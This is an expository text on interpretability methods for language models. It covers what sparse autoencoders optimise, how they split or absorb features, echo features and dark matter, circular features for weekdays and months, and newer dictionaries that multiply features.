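Most of the earlier tests need a researcher to guess the structure first, by choosing which words are the fillers, which positions are the roles, or which property a probe should predict. A wrong guess can make a structured code look unstructured. Unsupervised methods start from the activations alone. The most widely used, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), still relies on the assumption that an activation vector is a sum of separate features.

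### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of strengths, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a vector from the dictionary and adds up the results:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *c*)

reconstruction = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts *E*, *c* and the dictionary vectors to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over many activations:

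‖*h* − reconstruction‖² + λ × (number of non-zero strengths)

Gradual adjustments can't minimise a count directly, so researchers usually penalise the sum of the strengths instead, or keep only the *k* largest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the idea to neuroscientists who broke natural images into sparse sums of learned patterns and found that the patterns resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to. Older methods searched for the best strengths separately for each input, which would be too slow for a language model, so an SAE's encoder computes the strengths in one step.

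Each dictionary vector in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) contributes the same direction whatever else is active, so the decoder can't multiply a filler by a role. If the network uses a tensor product representation (TPR), the SAE has to store a separate vector for each filler-role pair, as it would for an arbitrary table of pair features. Any evidence that the pairs share fillers or roles would have to come from the geometry of the dictionary vectors.

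### Six parts or nine combinations

Suppose a network represents a coloured shape by adding one of three colour vectors to one of three shape vectors, and all six vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A dictionary of these six vectors reconstructs every object exactly with two active features, but a dictionary of nine vectors, one for each combination, does so with only one. With a penalty of λ per active feature, the nine-vector dictionary reduces the penalty from 2λ to λ. Penalising the sum of the feature strengths also favours the nine-vector dictionary if dictionary vectors must have length 1. The sum of the red and circle vectors has length √2, so one strength of about 1.41 replaces two strengths that add up to 2. A wide enough SAE would therefore learn the nine combinations instead of the network's six colour and shape vectors.

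Five attributes with ten values each give 50 parts and 100,000 combinations. A dictionary with fewer than 100,000 features can't have one for every combination, but it can have one for each of the common ones. At the extreme, a dictionary with one vector for every activation in the training data would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single feature, without separating it into parts.

Something similar seems to happen in language models. Wattenberg and Viégas describe an early dictionary that had no general feature for English prepositions. It had one for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry.

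The sparsity penalty also causes problems when one concept implies another. Every cat is an animal, so using a single vector for "cat and animal" incurs a smaller penalty than using two separate ones, and the general animal feature may stop responding to cats. Researchers call this absorption. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), studies of toy models generally find that SAEs recover the right features in favourable conditions but fail through absorption and splitting when the features form a hierarchy. One newer method learns both the features and the links between parent and child features.

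A combination feature labelled "red circle" is evidence of binding only if it stays inactive when a red square appears beside a blue circle. If a network represents a red circle beside a blue square as the sum red + circle + blue + square, the dictionary vectors for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square all match that activation equally well.

### Why activations alone can't identify the network's variables

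The sparsity penalty can also favour parts over pairs. Suppose there are two groups of nine features, with three from each group active at a time. A dictionary of the 18 parts would have six active features. An encoder with a dictionary of all 81 pairs, each combining one feature from each group, would activate nine if it treated the pairs alike. A well-tuned SAE would therefore learn the parts.

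But the network might still use the pairs, with its next layer responding to each one separately. Or, in the example with three colours and three shapes, the next layer might respond to colour alone, even though the SAE has learned combinations. The activations are identical in both cases, so an SAE trained on one layer can't show how later layers use them.

Testing whether the effects of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features add up requires intervening on the activations. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes removing features one at a time and in groups, while holding the rest of the activation fixed, and comparing the effect of removing a group with the sum of the individual effects. A linear decoder doesn't guarantee that the two will match, because later layers can make features reinforce or suppress one another.

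### Duplicate features and dark matter

Matrix binding should produce a recognisable pattern in a dictionary. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a network with *m* concepts, whose vectors are *v*₁ to *v*ₘ. It stores an ordered pair as *x* + *Ay*, where *x* and *y* are each a sum of a few concept vectors. Writing out the sums gives

*x* + *Ay* = (*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …) + (*b*₁*Av*₁ + *b*₂*Av*₂ + …).

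If *A* is a random rotation, the vectors *Av*₁, *Av*₂ and so on are nearly at right angles to the original ones. The activations are then sparse sums of 2*m* seemingly unrelated vectors, and a capable SAE will find all 2*m*. Every concept appears twice, once for each position in the pair. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. A list of three items would produce three copies of each concept, and a tree could produce more.

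Echo features could make models harder to steer, because the best direction for predicting a behaviour may not be the best one for controlling it. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token, so that the vector at token *i* becomes *t*ᵢ + *At*ᵢ₋₁, and suppose *v* is the direction for toxic language. If researchers train a probe at a harmless word that follows a toxic one, it will detect toxicity along the echo, *Av*. But the model's next word may depend more on *v*, in which case subtracting *Av* will do little to reduce toxicity in the output.

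Researchers could also use the duplicates to run the matrix binding test described earlier, which looks for a single matrix that turns features into their echoes. They would have to estimate the matrix from some of the echoes and test it on the rest, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions there is always a matrix that maps 4,096 linearly independent vectors exactly onto any set of targets.

Other kinds of binding could create far more features. If a network stores pairs of concepts as projected outer products of their vectors *x* and *y*, each pair can have its own vector, so *m* concepts can produce *m*² pair vectors. With 10,000 concepts, that is 100 million, most of them too rare for an SAE to learn. Two unrelated concepts that each occur once in 100,000 tokens would each appear about 5,000 times in 500 million tokens, but the chance of their appearing together even once would be about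 5%. Wattenberg and Viégas give "inspiring architecture" as an example of a concept pair and call structure that a dictionary misses "dark matter". Near-random labels that link two tokens could be another source of dark matter. For relations between tokens, they suggest training dictionaries on the differences between token vectors.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some features don't fit on a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, set out to distinguish features that need several dimensions from collections of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet either of these conditions:

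- *a* and *b* are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
- The feature is a mixture of two sets of cases that don't overlap, and in one set *b* is always zero. A code that gives each breed of dog its own axis is an example.

A two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes its coordinates independent or places a large share of its points on a straight line. A circle is irreducible because, however the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other, which rules out both.

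Real data rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two axes across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. The days of the week in GPT-2 had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.48.

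To find candidates, the researchers clustered the SAE's dictionary vectors by cosine similarity. This can find a circle because the sparsity penalty encourages the SAE to place many vectors around it, whereas using only a few vectors to span the circle's plane would require several to be active at once. Twelve evenly spaced vectors, for example, would be 30 degrees apart, giving neighbours a cosine similarity of 0.87. Linking every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold below 0.87 would join the whole ring into one cluster, even though vectors on opposite sides point in opposite directions. The researchers then reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time and scored the resulting points.

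Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the one for days ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th. Each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had similar circles for days and months. The researchers had already picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye, and they don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

A circle can arise from co-occurrence alone, as it did in Prieto and colleagues' networks, so a model may have one without using it. To test whether models use their circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it got only eight weekday questions right, about what it would get by guessing.

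For Llama and Mistral, the researchers trained a probe to locate the circle in the activation at the starting day or month. They then moved the activation's point on the circle to another day's place and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. When they moved the point inside or outside the circle in Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Mistral also placed phrases such as "very late on Monday" closer to the following day, which suggests the circle represents continuous time.

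Edits also worked in the plane that the SAE had found. The researchers measured the score of the original answer minus that of the new one, so a negative value favors the new answer. At layer 8 of Mistral, edits in the SAE's plane gave a difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a probe trained at that layer. At layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave −2.32, while the layer 8 probe gave 0.03. These experiments show that the circle carries enough information to determine the answer, but not that the models rely on it alone, because averaging the rest of the activation would remove any other record of the day.

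### Whether a circle has parts

By the criteria used for binding, a circle is a one-place feature with several dimensions. "Tuesday" has no slots to fill, and its point on the circle has no constituents, that is, no separate codes for other elements. The structure is in the relations between the points for different days, since moving forward two days is always the same rotation. If a model uses that rotation to find its answer, the points together form a structural representation in Shea's sense.

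The binding problem arises again when one vector has to represent two days. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are evenly spaced around the circle, Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43). Their sum is (0.10, −0.43) whether a trip runs from Monday to Friday or from Friday to Monday, so the network would need another way to mark the start day.

A structured code may even count as reducible. Suppose subjects and objects vary independently and a TPR stores them in orthogonal subspaces. A rotation can then separate the code into two independent parts, so the definition classes it as two features. Finding these parts would be helpful, because they correspond to the roles, but the example shows that irreducibility is a different property from constituent structure.

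### Grouping features by when they occur

Clustering features by direction can miss ones that belong together. For example, two features that lie along the axes of a circle's plane have a cosine similarity of zero, even though both help represent the same circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked instead at which features are active at the same time.

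Researchers trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Ideally, an SAE would use a small, fixed group of features to represent all the values of a concept such as temperature, but these SAEs spread each concept over many partly redundant features. When the concept was calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so were active on years ten apart, and others that responded to the decade. A feature for "ends in 4" is a pair feature because it represents the pairing of one digit with one position.

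To group the features, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a pattern of active features is proportional to

exp(sum of *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ over all pairs + sum of *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ over all features).

The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to occur together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong value of either sign indicates that two features belong to the same group. Negative values count because features in the same group can exclude each other, as those for different days usually do. In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings and a simpler co-occurrence measure separated the concepts best, while cosine similarity failed. Without labels, the method also found an unfamiliar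 group that represents how imprecise a scientific measurement is. But the comparison involved only nine features, and the researchers warn that features with mixed meanings make the groupings unreliable.

The same method might find roles. A simple sentence has only one subject, so cats-as-subject and dogs-as-subject exclude each other, while either can occur with any object. Researchers could therefore use strong negative couplings to sort pair features by role without naming the roles first. This would work equally well for a TPR and for arbitrary pair features, so to tell them apart, researchers would still have to look for a single matrix that links subject features to object features.

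### Learning the roles

Role learning is an intermediate approach. The method Soulos and colleagues introduced in 2019 assumes that the code is a linearly transformed TPR with words as fillers, but doesn't specify the roles. A recurrent network reads the command and gives each word a weighted mixture of 50 role vectors. Training adjusts the assignments, role vectors and filler vectors together so that the TPR matches the activations. A penalty encourages each word to have a single role.

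They applied it to the network that carries out SCAN commands:

| Role scheme | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, with mixtures of roles | 94.8% |
| Learned, with one role per word, after refitting | 92.4% |
| Learned, with one role per word, without refitting | 81.7% |
| Wickelroles (the two neighbours) | 44.0% |
| Bidirectional | 10.7% |
| Right-to-left | 7.0% |
| Left-to-right | 6.7% |
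| Bag of words | 4.5% |
| Tree positions | 4.3% |

The 92.4% is the most informative result because a single role from a fixed list can carry much less information about neighbouring words than a mixture of 50 vectors. The mixture can take infinitely many values, so it could carry that information as well as a word's position.

Soulos and colleagues also applied the method to the four sentence encoders from the 2018 study. For three of them, its squared error was 7 to 41% lower than that of a bag of words. The researchers still saw no evidence of compositional structure in the encoders, and a scheme with 50 roles has more freedom to fit than a bag of words anyway.

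### Dictionaries that multiply features

Several recent dictionaries go beyond sums. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the usual encoder but added products of features to the decoder:

reconstruction = sum of *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + sum of *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ*b*ᵢⱼ + similar terms for triples

PolySAE's main example is "Starbucks", which activates both a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature. The product of the two adds a direction that neither has alone. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so PolySAE builds the pair vectors from a small shared set of directions. This adds only about 3% to the number of parameters for GPT-2.

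The researchers compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three types of SAE for each. When they used a single feature to classify texts by properties such as topic or language, the average F1 score was about 8% higher with PolySAE. For one type of SAE, the score rose from 67.1 to 77.9 on GPT-2 but only from 67.7 to 68.4 on Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini rated 12% of 70,000 interactions as highly interpretable.

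These results are weak evidence that the activations contain such products. If they did, adding products to the decoder should reduce the reconstruction error, but the reported error was higher in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in only three. Constraints on PolySAE's dictionary may have offset some of the benefit. PolySAE's features also steered GPT-2 towards the combined concept better than ordinary SAE features did for 21 of 27 concepts. But the steering experiment added the two features' ordinary directions, *d*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ, so it didn't test the product terms directly.

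Koromilas and colleagues cite Smolensky's tensor products as a precedent, but a TPR multiplies each filler only by its own role, whereas PolySAE multiplies features that are already in one list. If the active features were cats, dogs, subject and object, the products would include

cats × subject, cats × object, dogs × subject and dogs × object

for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". PolySAE can represent the special meaning of two concepts that occur together, but it can represent who chased whom only if its individual features already do.

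*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) also added interactions to an SAE, this time for OpenLLaMA 3B. Training everything together reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3%, but most of the improvement seems to come from extra linear terms. In an earlier version, which added the new terms to a finished SAE, linear terms accounted for 95.5% of the correction. Claflin also measured how much the reconstructions distorted the model's predictions. In the jointly trained version, the linear terms alone reduced this distortion by 50.9% and the interactions alone by 8.6%. Using both increased the reduction only to 51.9%.

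Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, put the multiplication in the encoder as well. Their features, which they call latents, respond to squares and products of the activation's own numbers. For example, a latent could compute

(*w*₁ · *h*)² + (*w*₂ · *h*)².

If *w*₁ and *w*₂ span the plane of the weekday circle, this latent has the same value for every day, because all the days are equally far from the centre. One latent can therefore represent "day of the week", and the position in its plane shows which day. An ordinary SAE would need several features to represent the same circle.

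On Qwen 3.5 0.8B, latents that combined several directions reconstructed activations better than latents with one direction each, and unrestricted quadratic latents did better still. Five dimensions captured most of the combined latents well. Dooms and colleagues did not intervene on the latents, so it isn't yet known whether the model uses these shapes.

In autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, individual latents were only 15 to 50% similar, but the overall subspaces were more than 90% similar when the penalties were close. The subspace is therefore a more reliable finding than any particular division of it into features.
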